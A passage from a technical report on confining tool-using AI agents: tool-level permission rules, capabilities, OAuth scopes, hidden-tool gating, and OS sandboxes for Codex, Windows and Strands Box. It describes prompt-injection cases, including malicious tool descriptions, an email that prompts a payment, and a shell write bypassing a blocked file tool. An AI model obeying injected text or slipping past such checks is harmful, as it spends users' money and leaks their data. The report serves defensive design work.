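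However, a skill can't enforce its rules. If the model overlooks the line about earlier refunds, the customer may get the money twice. The refund tool's code would prevent this. A skill also can't give the agent access to a service it couldn't already reach. Anthropic therefore describes skills and MCP as complementary, and companies such as Canva and Notion now publish skills alongside their MCP servers. An agent can also write its own skills by saving code that worked with a description of how to use it.

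### HEART

HEART, a system from September 2026, puts a small language model between the agent and each tool. In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,519 functions and wrapped each one so that it accepts requests in ordinary language. They call these wrappers "tool primitives", but each serves a single function, so they are purpose-built in this report's sense.

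In their notation, the wrapper for tool *i* is

*P*ᵢ(*x*; *c*) = *M*([*s*ᵢ; *c*; *x*])

Here *x* is the request, *c* is optional context such as the result of an earlier call, *s*ᵢ is the tool's schema, and *M* is the language model. The brackets mean that the model receives *x*, *c* and *s*ᵢ as one text. It works out the arguments, runs the function and returns the result. All the wrappers use the same model, Qwen3-8B, and differ only in the schema they give it.

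The same small model also acts as a planner that divides the user's request into steps, a router that writes the request for each wrapper, and a verifier that checks each result. If a result fails, the planner receives an explanation and can revise the plan up to three times.

| Benchmark and measure | HEART | Best commercial model tested |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, tasks passed | 75.1% | 73.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
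| NESTFUL, entire sequence of calls correct | 44% | 40% (GPT-5.4) |
| 50 everyday tasks, completed | 84% | 24% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

In a test of customer service conversations, HEART used about three times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and took slightly longer, but it cost about a seventh as much because tokens from a small model are cheap.

Removing the wrappers and the searchable collection reduced HEART's ToolBench score from 75.1% to 16.1%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the wrappers' ordinary-language interface matters most, but they removed the search too, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Retrying also contributes a lot. Without revised plans, HEART scored 47.6%, below the 57.5% that GPT-5.4 achieved with a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The results show that a small model can compete when it has search, wrappers and several attempts, but not that a frontier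 model would benefit from the wrappers.

The large gap on the 50 everyday tasks calls for similar caution. Jin and colleagues wrote these tasks themselves, and they say the commercial models found suitable options but failed to take the next step, such as making a booking. HEART's collection includes 54 handmade tools for filling in forms, clicking buttons and similar actions, so the test may partly measure access to such tools.

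The evaluation also included attacks in which someone adds a tool with a malicious description so that the agent will choose it. These succeeded in 66% to 82% of attempts against the commercial models and never against HEART, whose planner doesn't read tool descriptions. But HEART's wrappers do read the schemas, as the formula shows, and the tests did not cover malicious text in a tool's results.

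### Named calls from code

These designs give the model a few general operations, such as searching and running code, but most keep the named functions underneath. Where those functions remain, software can check individual calls to them. For example, when a script written by Claude calls `get_expenses`, the developer's software receives a separate request with the tool's name, the employee's number and the quarter. A `caller` field identifies the script that made the call.

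The model can write a single script for the 40 refunds while keeping each refund a separate call that a permission rule can check. If the script calls `refund_duplicate_charge` once for each order, the harness receives 40 named requests, each with an order number, and a rule could refuse one for an order from April. If the agent used a shell instead, the harness would receive only `python refund.py`.

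OpenAI advises developers to check permissions and arguments for every call, including calls from code. A tool that requires approval can pause the script. OpenAI still recommends ordinary calls by default for changes to data, because they make it clearer what someone has authorized. A script could also fail after 23 refunds and then restart from the beginning. OpenAI recommends making tools safe to repeat, as the refund tool already is.

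Checking named calls protects a service only if the script has no other way to reach it. OpenAI's sandbox has no direct network access and can't start other programs. In the original Code Mode, the sandbox can't access the internet, and the software outside it holds the keys and adds them to approved requests, so the model's code can't leak them. If the agent also had an ordinary shell and the payment key, it could bypass the refund tool and its checks. But a restricted sandbox may make the agent less capable, which could partly explain why programmatic tool calling scored below bash in *Is Bash All You Need?*.

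With Cloudflare's two-tool server, the harness receives one call to `execute` with a piece of JavaScript. Cloudflare's server makes the individual requests and limits them to the permissions the user selected when connecting the agent. If those permissions cover both changing and deleting a firewall rule, the harness would have to work out what the JavaScript would do in order to block only deletions.

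## What should a permission be attached to?

A rule against deleting firewall settings works only where software can recognize a deletion. Developers can attach such a rule to a tool, the arguments of a call, the record the call would change, or the key the agent uses. Their choice determines how closely the agent's permissions can match its task.

The usual standard for a good match is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). By this standard, an agent that summarizes invoices should not be able to pay them. Most agents fall short because they run with ambient authority, like the agent with the shell and the payment key in the refund example.

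### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a company lost its billing records because of ambient authority. Tymshare rented out time on its computers, and its customers could use a compiler that wrote debugging notes to any file they named. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to every file there, including the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the compiler overwrote it.

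The operating system had checked only whether the compiler could write to that file. The compiler had authority from both its user and Tymshare but could not specify which it was using. Hardy explains that the obvious repairs fail because a check for the billing file would miss other sensitive files, and a ban on the whole directory would block people who had a right to write there. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Each change to those rules either added a permission that opened a hole in a previously secure program or added a restriction that broke a legitimate one.

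Hardy's solution was the capability, a computer security term that Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging notes. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability to pass, and the file's name alone would not grant access. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

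*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, traces the same failure in an agent. A user asks the agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a request for payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user's task only involved reading. The finance agent has a valid key, so the payment service accepts the request. The service can verify who is calling but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

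According to Surapani and colleagues, strict use of capabilities would make confused deputies impossible, though they found no agent framework that enforces it throughout. Their claim seems too optimistic for an agent that needs two capabilities in one task. The compiler's programmer knew which line of code wrote the statistics, so the compiler could use the right capability for each file. A model with one capability for the inbox and another for payments could still follow an instruction in an email to make a payment. Capabilities help most if the agent doesn't hold the payment capability while it reads the email.

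### Five levels of permission

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which developers can narrow an agent's authority. The last column applies each level to the shop that has to refund 40 double charges.

| Level | What the developer limits | In the refund job |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | which tools the agent can see | the agent sees `refund` but not `close_account` |
| Step | whether the current step needs the tool | no refunds until an employee has approved the list of orders |
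| Arguments | the object, recipient or amount | only the 40 approved orders, up to $100 each |
| Returned data | how much the model receives | order numbers, dates and amounts, but no addresses or card details |
| Sub-agents | what authority a helper agent inherits | the helper that drafts the letters can't issue refunds |

Shortening the tool list is the simplest measure, but each remaining tool keeps its full power. An email tool meant for 40 customers can still write to anyone. The large cloud platforms offer roughly this kind of limit. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service can then confirm that an agent may call it, but not whether the call belongs to the user's task. More precise systems include AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step, and Progent, which checks every call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, such as a list of permitted email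 recipients.

Limiting the data a tool returns helps because a model can't leak an address it never received. But several pieces of harmless information can reveal something sensitive when combined. For example, an assistant that can read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of them reveals separately. Surapani and colleagues consider this one of the main unsolved problems. Rules that check each call separately also miss dangerous sequences of allowed actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email.

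When one agent passes work to another, the second often gets more authority than its task needs, because the first shortens the instructions but hands over all of its access. Macaroons, a kind of access token, can prevent this because whoever holds one can add restrictions before passing it on. An agent with a token for 40 refunds could add "only these ten orders, until 5 p.m." before giving it to a helper. The payment service can enforce these restrictions only if it understands them. Versions designed for agents are still early proposals, and Surapani and colleagues caution that the apparent agreement on this approach comes from a few sources.

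### What software can tell from a call

A rule can test the call `refund(order, amount)` because a programmer fixed the meaning of each part. The first argument always identifies an order and the second is always a sum of money.

A shell command is the text of a program, and its effects depend on the files it reads, the programs installed on the computer and the data that arrives while it runs. For example, the command `python refund.py` contains no order number or refund amount. The harness could read the script, but it would then have to predict what the script will do, and computer scientists have proved that no program can do this correctly for every program.

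Developers often respond with a list of allowed commands. A list limited to commands with one narrow effect blocks much of what makes a shell useful, while a list that includes general-purpose programs permits whatever those programs can do. Tymshare's rules for opening files had the same problem. A list of allowed commands can still catch accidents and spare people some questions about routine commands, but it doesn't reliably limit what the agent can do.

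Browser agents have a similar problem. Christodorescu and colleagues note that rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, because the meaning of a click depends on the page. But if a rule is too abstract, such as "do only what the refund requires", software may have nothing definite to check. They describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the messages between the browser and the website. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send such a message before the website can act, and the website's developers can describe what each message means.

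### A rule for forty refunds

Suppose the shop's agent has a tool, `refund(order, amount)`, that returns money to the card that paid for the order. An employee has approved a list of 40 orders. The harness could apply this rule:

```
allow refund(order, amount) if
    order is on the approved list of 40 orders
    and amount is at most $100
    and this order has had no earlier refund
otherwise refuse
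```

The agent can pay out at most 40 × $100 = $4,000. This limit holds regardless of the model's reasoning or what a stranger's email contains, as long as the tool is the agent's only way to access the money.

Without the last condition, the agent could refund $100 on the same order repeatedly, and this rule would not limit the total. The software must therefore keep a record of refunds, and must reserve an order before sending the money so that two simultaneous calls can't both succeed.

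The rule limits the damage from a wrong list but doesn't correct it. If the employee had approved all 43 groups from the first search, the limit would be $4,300, and three customers could get refunds for orders they really did place twice. If the agent could edit the approved list, an injected instruction could influence which customers get refunds.

A tighter rule would set a separate limit for each order. If the extra charges average $35, the shop owes its customers $1,400, so the agent could overpay by up to $2,600 under the $100 limit. If each order's limit were its actual extra charge, the agent could not overpay as long as the list was correct.

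A shell with the payment key has no comparable limit. With Anthropic's *Bash tool*, for example, the developer's application keeps one shell session open between calls, so environment variables persist. These are named values that programs can read, and developers often use them for keys. A key that one command needs is then available to every later command. Suppose the shop took 5,000 payments in March, averaging $60. A key that can refund any of them exposes $300,000 from that month alone, which is 75 times the limit under the rule. If the key leaks, the exposure continues after the job until someone cancels the key.

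The agent can still use a shell to find the double charges, provided the refund tool holds the key and the shell can't read it.

### AC4A's permissions on resources

A rule attached to `refund` doesn't stop an agent from issuing refunds another way, such as through a browser that is logged in to the payment company's website. Li and colleagues found this weakness in coding agents when the shell completed a write that the file tool had blocked.

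*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead attaches permissions to the resource, the thing the agent wants to read or change. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission combines an action with part of the tree, such as reading June 2026, and permission for a year covers all its months.

When an agent calls a programming interface, AC4A intercepts the call. The application supplies a function that uses the arguments to determine which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, reading a calendar from January 1 to February 15, 2026, requires permission for 46 days. If the user has granted only January, 15 days remain, so AC4A refuses the call. An application can simplify this by rounding up to whole months, but the user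 would then have to grant all of February.

For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to the same resources. AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts the agent lacks permission for before the agent sees the page. One permission for June therefore applies to both calls and the calendar's website.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game, where it protected the history of past games, and on a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent had permission to read the calendar for June 2026, so AC4A let it check that month but blocked it from reading July or adding an event on June 29. AC4A also blocked the agent from booking a particular flight until the user allowed it, and then from accessing the credit card until the user allowed that separately.

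The demonstrations show that the mechanism can work with real applications, but not how well it would work in daily use. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and did not measure task success, errors or how often a user would have to grant permissions.

AC4A depends heavily on the links between resources and operations, and it cannot check whether an application's function is correct. Parts of a web page that nobody has linked to a resource stay visible, so an omission can expose data. Sharma and Grossman wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help, which shows that outsiders can add support for a website, but a redesign by Microsoft could break the file.

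AC4A could express part of the refund rule by granting one permission for each of the 40 orders, but it can't directly express the $100 limit. In Sharma and Grossman's similar example, allowing a checkout only below $200 would need its own resource in the tree. AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them, so they don't limit each order to one refund. Rules about arguments are better for limiting amounts and frequency. If the agent also has a browser, the refund job needs permissions on resources too, because they are better at covering several routes to the same object.

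### OAuth scopes and MCP

Most online services control outside access with OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to their account without sharing their password. When the user approves the app's request, the service issues a token with one or more scopes, which are names, such as `email.send`, for kinds of access.

A scope such as "calendar" is too coarse for most requests to an agent. A user who wants to add one event may have to let the agent view, change and delete every other event too. Separate scopes for reading and writing help, but they don't specify a date or a purpose. Surapani and colleagues point out that `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the agent needs, who may receive the contents, how often the agent may read them or that access should end with the task. The user also approves the scope before the agent has decided what to do.

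MCP inherits these limits. The November 2025 version of its specification makes authorization optional and bases it on OAuth for servers reached over the web. If a token lacks a scope that a call needs, the server can reject the call and name the missing scope, and the agent's software can then ask the user for it. This lets an agent start with little access and request more as needed. However, the server decides what each scope covers, so granting `payments` in the middle of a task gives the agent as much access as granting it at the start.

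Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets an authorization request include details of a particular transaction. For the refund job, these could be the 40 order numbers and the $100 limit, if the payment company defined fields for them and checked them. According to Surapani and colleagues, the unsolved problem is turning a request in ordinary language into such details, rather than putting them in a token.

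Where the check takes place also matters. A check near the model can use more information about the task, but it is easier to bypass than a check at the service, where often the only information available is which agent holds the token. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

### Hiding risky tools until the agent needs them

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies least privilege to the list of tools the model sees at each step. Its method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, keeps a risky tool off that list until the task needs it and a trustworthy source has authorized it. The harness must also reject any call to a tool that isn't on the current list.

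Each tool has a record of what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts must be established before the model can see it. For `send_email`, one such fact is that the recipient has been confirmed. At every step, the software searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads to the goal:

cost = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The software scores a sequence of steps by adding the number of steps to λ times the total risk. The developer sets λ, and a higher value makes the software avoid risk more strongly. If λ is 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software chooses three low-risk steps instead, which score 3. The software then shows the model only the tools for the next step. If that step needs a risky tool that hasn't been authorized, the software either shows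 the model a tool that can obtain authorization or requests help.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with about 100 tools for calendars, email and files. They injected instructions into 80 of the tasks, using three wordings. In the main test, a simple program replaced the model and followed every injected instruction that called for a tool visible to it.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number of risky tools shown | Successful attacks |
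|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that can run in the current state | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next step on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next step with Iyer and Babu's method, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

The program completed every task in all five conditions. When Iyer and Babu lowered λ to 0.5, success with their method fell to 89%. The software sometimes chose a risky shortcut and then had to hide the tool it needed because nobody had authorized that tool.

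The zero in the last row follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness withholds. Seven real language models produced the same 25% and 0% for the last two methods. They called the dangerous tool every time it was visible, but the harness forced them to choose a tool where their provider allowed this, so the test doesn't show how often they would have obeyed if free to refuse.

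The more useful result is that hiding the tools didn't stop the agent from completing tasks that needed them. But Iyer and Babu had specified each task's goal and every tool's requirements and effects in advance. Nobody could write such a specification for a shell, because its effects depend on the command.

The method also stops protecting a tool once the model can see it. In one task, the agent has to reply to an email from Dana about a budget. Reading it counts as confirming the recipient, so `send_email` becomes available after the agent has read a message that could contain an injection. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent bad arguments to an authorized tool, so the harness would also need a rule that the reply can go only to Dana. The defense fails completely if the text of an email can establish the authorization.

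### When an action should have its own tool

Most actions don't justify a separate tool if the agent can already perform them with a shell. The case for one is strongest when software has to match the action to a rule, or a person has to understand it, before it happens.

A separate tool is useful for an action that nobody can undo, because a check afterwards would be too late. It is also useful for an action that spends money or discloses information, because the tool can take the amount or recipient as an argument, which a rule can then check. It also helps when someone has to approve the action or find out later who authorized it. An employee can judge a request to refund $35 on a particular order much more easily than a request to run `python refund.py`.

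Iyer and Babu use similar criteria to grade risk: whether an action is reversible, whether outsiders can see its effects, and whether it transfers value. Two people graded the tools, and when they disagreed, as they did about whether creating a draft email carries any risk, Iyer and Babu used the higher grade. Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval from a person for external messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software releases. Neither paper tested whether these actions need separate tools, so the criteria are a reasoned recommendation rather than an experimental result.

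Developers get conflicting advice. OpenAI prefers ordinary tool calls when an agent changes data, which supports having separate tools for such changes. Schmid instead keeps almost everything in the shell and has the harness screen for destructive actions. His approach is more reasonable for code than for payments, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code.

In the refund job, the agent can use a shell to search the charges, group them and draft the letters. Issuing a refund and sending a letter should each have its own tool. Actions of the same type may need different treatment. Deleting a temporary file can stay in the shell, but deleting the only copy of a customer's record should have its own tool.

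Disclosure is the hardest of these actions to confine to a tool. Restricting who the email tool can send to protects customer data only if something outside the shell stops the agent from sending the data another way.

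## How can a general-purpose shell be confined?

The operating system can stop a shell from sending data out, even though a command's effects are hard for software to predict from its text. Any program the agent writes must go through the kernel to open a file or make a connection. For example, when the agent runs `python refund.py`, the kernel receives requests to start Python, open the script, open the file of charges, and connect to the payment company's server. If the sandbox allows the files but no connections, the kernel blocks the last request without having to analyze the script, and no refund goes out.

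*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. It explains why a harness can't replace operating-system limits. A harness can inspect a tool call before running it, but once the command starts another program, the harness can't monitor or control what that program does. Operating-system limits cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

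This kind of sandboxing adds little delay. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running models, reports an extra 50 milliseconds per call on Linux, 110 on a Mac and 164 on Windows. Over a run of 300 calls, that adds 15 to 49 seconds.

### Codex's default limits

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, explains how Codex applies such limits on a programmer's own computer. The user chooses a permission profile, a named set of rules about which files commands can read or write and whether they can use the network. The built-in profile `:workspace` has these defaults:

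| Default | Reason | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write inside the project | Codex can edit code without asking about every change | A harmful change inside the project is still possible |
| The project's `.git` and `.codex` folders are read-only | They hold Codex's settings and scripts that Git, the version control program, runs automatically | Git saves new versions in `.git`, so saving one probably needs extra permission |
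| Commands can read most files that the user can read | Compilers and other tools need files outside the project | Some of those files may contain secret keys |
| Commands have no network access | They can't upload what they read | They can't download packages that the project needs |

The last two defaults depend on each other. Commands can read a key stored elsewhere on the computer, but without a network connection they can't upload it. A user who turns on the network to download packages weakens that protection, unless they also limit which files commands can read or which sites commands can reach. The network block applies only to commands. Codex itself sends their output to a model in the cloud, so a key that a command prints still reaches the model's provider.

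Users can write narrower profiles. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the documentation for these profiles, a rule for a specific file or folder overrides a rule for the folder around it. If two rules name the same path, a refusal beats a permission. A profile for the shop's refund job might look like this:

```
[permissions.refunds.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.refunds.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
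"." = "write"
"approved-orders.csv" = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The first rule lets commands read the system files that common tools need, and nothing else outside the project. Inside the project, the agent can write scripts and save results, but it can't edit the list of orders that an employee approved. It also can't read files ending in `.env`, where developers often keep keys. Network access is off because the profile doesn't enable it.

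A company's administrators can limit which profiles employees can choose. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected sites, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Enforcement on macOS, Linux and Windows

Codex uses each operating system's sandboxing features, and every program that a command starts inherits the command's limits. On a Mac, Codex writes a policy for Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox. For Linux, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a combination of two kernel features. Landlock limits which files a process can use, and seccomp filters its system calls, which lets Codex block network connections. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen) also names bubblewrap, a Linux program that gives a command its own restricted view of the computer's files.

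Codex was harder to confine on Windows. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without limits. AppContainer, the Windows sandbox for apps, suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance, but Codex runs shells, package managers and whatever other programs the agent chooses. Wiesen also rejected Windows Sandbox, a throwaway virtual machine, because Codex has to work with the user's own files and tools. Windows Sandbox is also not included in the Home edition of Windows.

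His team built a sandbox from other parts of Windows. To limit where commands can write, Codex creates an artificial identity named `sandbox-write` and gives it write access to the project, but not to protected folders such as `.git`. Codex then runs each command in a mode where Windows allows a write only if both the account running the command and at least one identity on a short list, which includes `sandbox-write`, have access.

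Blocking the network took two attempts. The first changed settings that most programs consult before connecting, sending their traffic to a dead address. This stopped ordinary tools, but a program could still connect if it ignored the settings, as some harmless programs would have and a malicious one could.

Windows Firewall can enforce a block on a particular user account, but the agent's commands ran under the same account as the user's other programs. To separate them, Codex now creates two extra accounts, one with a firewall block and one without, and runs each command under one of them. Setup requires an administrator's approval. It also has to give the new accounts permission to read many of the user's files, because Windows normally keeps each user's files private from other users.

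In June 2026, Microsoft announced a general version of this kind of protection. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let a developer write one policy and have Windows enforce it with different degrees of separation. The announcement promised an early preview of two of these:

- Process isolation limits the files and network domains that a program can reach. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, already used it at the time.
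- Session isolation runs the agent under its own account, away from the user's screen, clipboard and keyboard. Windows records the agent's actions under that account, so an administrator can tell them apart from the user's.

Small virtual machines, which would provide stronger separation, and Linux containers were still planned. The announcement includes no measurements of how well MXC resists attacks. By October 2026, Unsloth was using MXC for its sandbox on Windows.

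### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own set of files and installed software but shares the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that uses fewer resources.

| | What it shares with the user's computer | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on ordinary processes, as in Codex | kernel, installed programs and many files | the agent works in the programmer's existing setup | private files may remain readable |
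| Container | kernel, plus any folders the user adds | other files are out of reach | someone has to recreate the setup |
| Virtual machine | only what the user adds | a fault in its kernel doesn't directly expose the computer's own | someone has to recreate the setup, and it uses more resources |

OpenAI chose the first design for Codex because many programmers have customized their laptops over years. Copying that setup into a container takes work, and some tasks still depend on tools outside the container.

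An agent that runs on a company's servers doesn't need to reproduce a personal laptop, so stronger separation has fewer drawbacks. Cloudflare's *Sandbox* describes a container that runs in its own virtual machine and can't read the agent's storage or keys. The container has no internet access by default. If a developer turns on unrestricted access, the model's commands can send anything they can read to any server. Files in the sandbox disappear when the container stops, unless the developer saves a copy.

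A virtual machine can also work on a laptop if it needs only the project's files. A University of Cambridge guide describes microVMs from Docker, a maker of container software. Commands in the microVM can use the project's files, a separate copy of Docker, and whatever network access a policy allows. They can't reach the computer's other files, its processes or its own copy of Docker.

A developer who uses a virtual machine also has to decide whether to run the agent itself inside it. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) keeps the agent outside and sends only its commands to the sandbox. This prevents the agent from changing its own software and makes the boundary easier to inspect. He released three prototypes that work with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The user chooses which folders the sandbox can read, whether it can change them, and which sites it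 can reach.

Willison considers sandboxing especially useful for small, cheap models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. A sandbox "doesn't depend on any model's judgment", so its limits hold equally for weak and strong models.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) describes how OpenAI's toolkit for building agents also separates the harness from the container where model-written code runs. Keys can stay with the harness, away from that code. The harness keeps a record of the run, so if a container fails, the agent can continue in a new one from the last saved point.

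### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more. Its main concern is prompt injection hidden in something the agent reads, such as project files or MCP server replies.

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Required** | |
| Allow network connections only to known-good destinations | An attacker could otherwise receive stolen data or control the computer remotely |
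| Block writes outside the project | Some files elsewhere run automatically or determine where other programs send data |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | They can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, or instructions that affect the agent's later work |
| **Recommended** | |
| Block reads outside the project | The agent can't explore the rest of the computer |
| Put the whole programming environment in the sandbox | Its extensions and local MCP servers could otherwise run without limits |
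| Give the sandbox its own kernel | A fault in a shared kernel could affect the whole computer |
| Ask for approval every time the agent needs an exception | One approval shouldn't cover later actions |
| Keep secrets out of the agent's environment | The agent can't reveal a key that it doesn't have |
| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Code and secrets would otherwise build up in it |

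NVIDIA suggests that an agent should never change configuration files, even with the user's approval; users would have to edit them directly. A company-wide list, which no employee could override, would forbid access to certain files. The agent could freely read and write the remaining files in the project. Apart from a short list of specific exceptions, the software would refuse everything else unless the user approved it case by case.

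Codex's `:workspace` profile nearly meets the three requirements. It turns the network off, limits writing to the project and temporary folders, and protects important settings, though a user can override that protection in a custom profile. It departs from the recommendations by allowing broad reads and sharing the computer's kernel. NVIDIA bases its list on its red team's experience and gives no figures for how many attacks each control prevents, so it is hard to say how much safety OpenAI gives up for convenience. A user whose project needs few outside files can avoid much of the risk from broad reads by using a narrower profile.

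These controls also have to be running. GitLab offers a sandbox for agents that work on its platform, but if the sandbox can't start, the agent normally runs without it, and the job can finish successfully with only a warning in its log. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead, although GitLab can't guarantee this for projects that supply their own software image. GitLab also warns that every allowed service extends what the agent can reach, because that service has its own connections.

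### Using a key without holding it

An agent often needs a key to do its job, so simply removing all keys isn't practical. Several systems instead let the agent use a key without ever holding it:

1. The real key stays outside the sandbox, for example in the operating system's password store.
2. The program in the sandbox receives a placeholder, a string that stands in for the key but that no outside service accepts.
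3. The program sends its request with the placeholder. The sandbox lets the request out only through a proxy, a trusted program that passes requests on.
4. The proxy checks that the destination is an approved one, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

An agent that prints every key it can find, or follows an injected instruction to email them to a stranger, can reveal only the placeholder.

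Help Net Security's *Nono* describes an open-source sandbox that uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. A process started under Nono's limits keeps them until it ends. Nono can also give each tool call its own placeholder, files and network destinations. This access expires when the call finishes, so later commands can't use it.

Cloudflare's proxy adds the key, so the agent doesn't need even a placeholder. *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares this with short-lived keys, which limit the damage from a leak, though many services don't support them. The proxy can also change its rules during a run. For example, it can let the agent download the packages it needs and then block its network access.

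A proxy that replaces keys still lets the agent use them. If the sandbox holds only a placeholder, the shop's payment key can't leak from it, but during the job a script could still request any refund the key allows. The proxy therefore also needs rules about which requests to allow.

One of Cloudflare's examples allows only GET requests, the type that web programs use to read data. If the payment company follows this convention, the shop could apply the same rule to its shell. The agent could then download the March charges with its scripts, but would have to use the refund tool to return money.

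### Strands Box

A GET-only rule checks each request separately, so it can't stop a harmful sequence of permitted actions. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, designed Strands Box to handle sequences as well. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes it as an open-source sandbox in developer preview for newer Macs, with Linux support planned.

Strands Box builds on an idea that Brooker (2026) set out in January in *Agent Safety is a Box*. Brooker, an AWS engineer, argues that training and careful instructions make an agent more useful but can't guarantee its safety, because its value comes from finding solutions that nobody planned. He says the guarantee has to come from ordinary software outside the agent, which checks every action at a single opening. In his example, a policy allows each order only one refund, for no more than its purchase price. This caps the company's loss, as the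 rule for the 40 refunds does.

In Strands Box, Seatbelt closes off the other ways out, and the agent's actions pass through four checkpoints:

- A shell interpreter runs the agent's shell commands.
- A Python interpreter runs its Python code.
- A broker handles calls to MCP servers.
- A gateway handles network traffic and replaces placeholder keys with real ones.

Each checkpoint submits actions to the same policy engine, which denies any action that no rule permits. AWS wrote a language named Dogwood for the rules. All four checkpoints also record events in one shared history, so a rule can depend on the agent's earlier actions with any tool.

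For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whether it read the file with a shell command or a Python script. In the refund job, the agent could read the customers' addresses to prepare the letters, but after that it could not send web requests from a script.

Another rule lets the agent publish code with `git push` only after the tests have passed. The history can show that the tests passed, but not that they were good enough to catch a serious mistake.

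A third rule limits a payment service to $100 a day. If the shop used this limit and each refund were $35, the agent could issue only two refunds a day and would need 20 days to finish the job. A limit of $1,400 would let it finish in one day and would still cap the loss. Unlike Codex's profiles, such a rule restricts what the agent does with a service it can already access, but someone has to set the limit for the task.

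When the engine blocks an action, it can report which rule applied. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post up to three messages to Slack in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that includes this limit, so the agent can wait instead of trying to work out what went wrong.

If a developer gives the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system limits that access, but the policy engine doesn't check or record what the agent reads and writes there. The rule about customer data would never take effect if the data were in such a folder, so the developer has to leave those files off the direct-access list so that the agent reaches them through the interpreters.

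Dogwood's rules can also be hard to read and write. Brooker responds that the best coding agents already write them well, and AWS supplies a skill to help. But a person still has to check that the agent wrote the intended rule, which is difficult if they find the language hard to read.

A more basic drawback is that Strands Box adds interpreters and programs that intercept network traffic, all of which must work correctly for the policy to hold. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, and tested it extensively, but Brooker acknowledges that "more code means more opportunity for bugs" and that a bug could let an action bypass the policy. The extra code makes Strands Box harder to verify than a simpler checkpoint, but its rules can follow a sequence of actions.

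### What the kernel can't judge

A kernel can identify the file a program opens and the server it connects to, but not the purpose of either action. If the shop lets the shell connect to the payment company, the kernel can't distinguish a correct refund from a mistaken one. Strands Box can also check the amount and the agent's earlier actions. It still can't determine whether a customer meant to place two identical orders, unless someone has recorded that information in a form a rule can test.

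A change that the sandbox permits can also cause harm later. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could follow every rule in the `:workspace` profile and still alter a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. OpenAI therefore also relies on training the model to use its access as the user intends.

A virtual machine doesn't remove this problem if it shares a writable project folder with the user's computer, as Willison's prototypes can. Cloudflare recommends checking command output before the agent acts on it outside the sandbox, because a file or web page in the sandbox may contain a prompt injection and the model may have other tools outside it.

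Reviewing the agent's changes before running them reduces the risk of delayed harm, but only if the reviewer recognizes the harmful change.

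## Who decides what is allowed while the agent is working?

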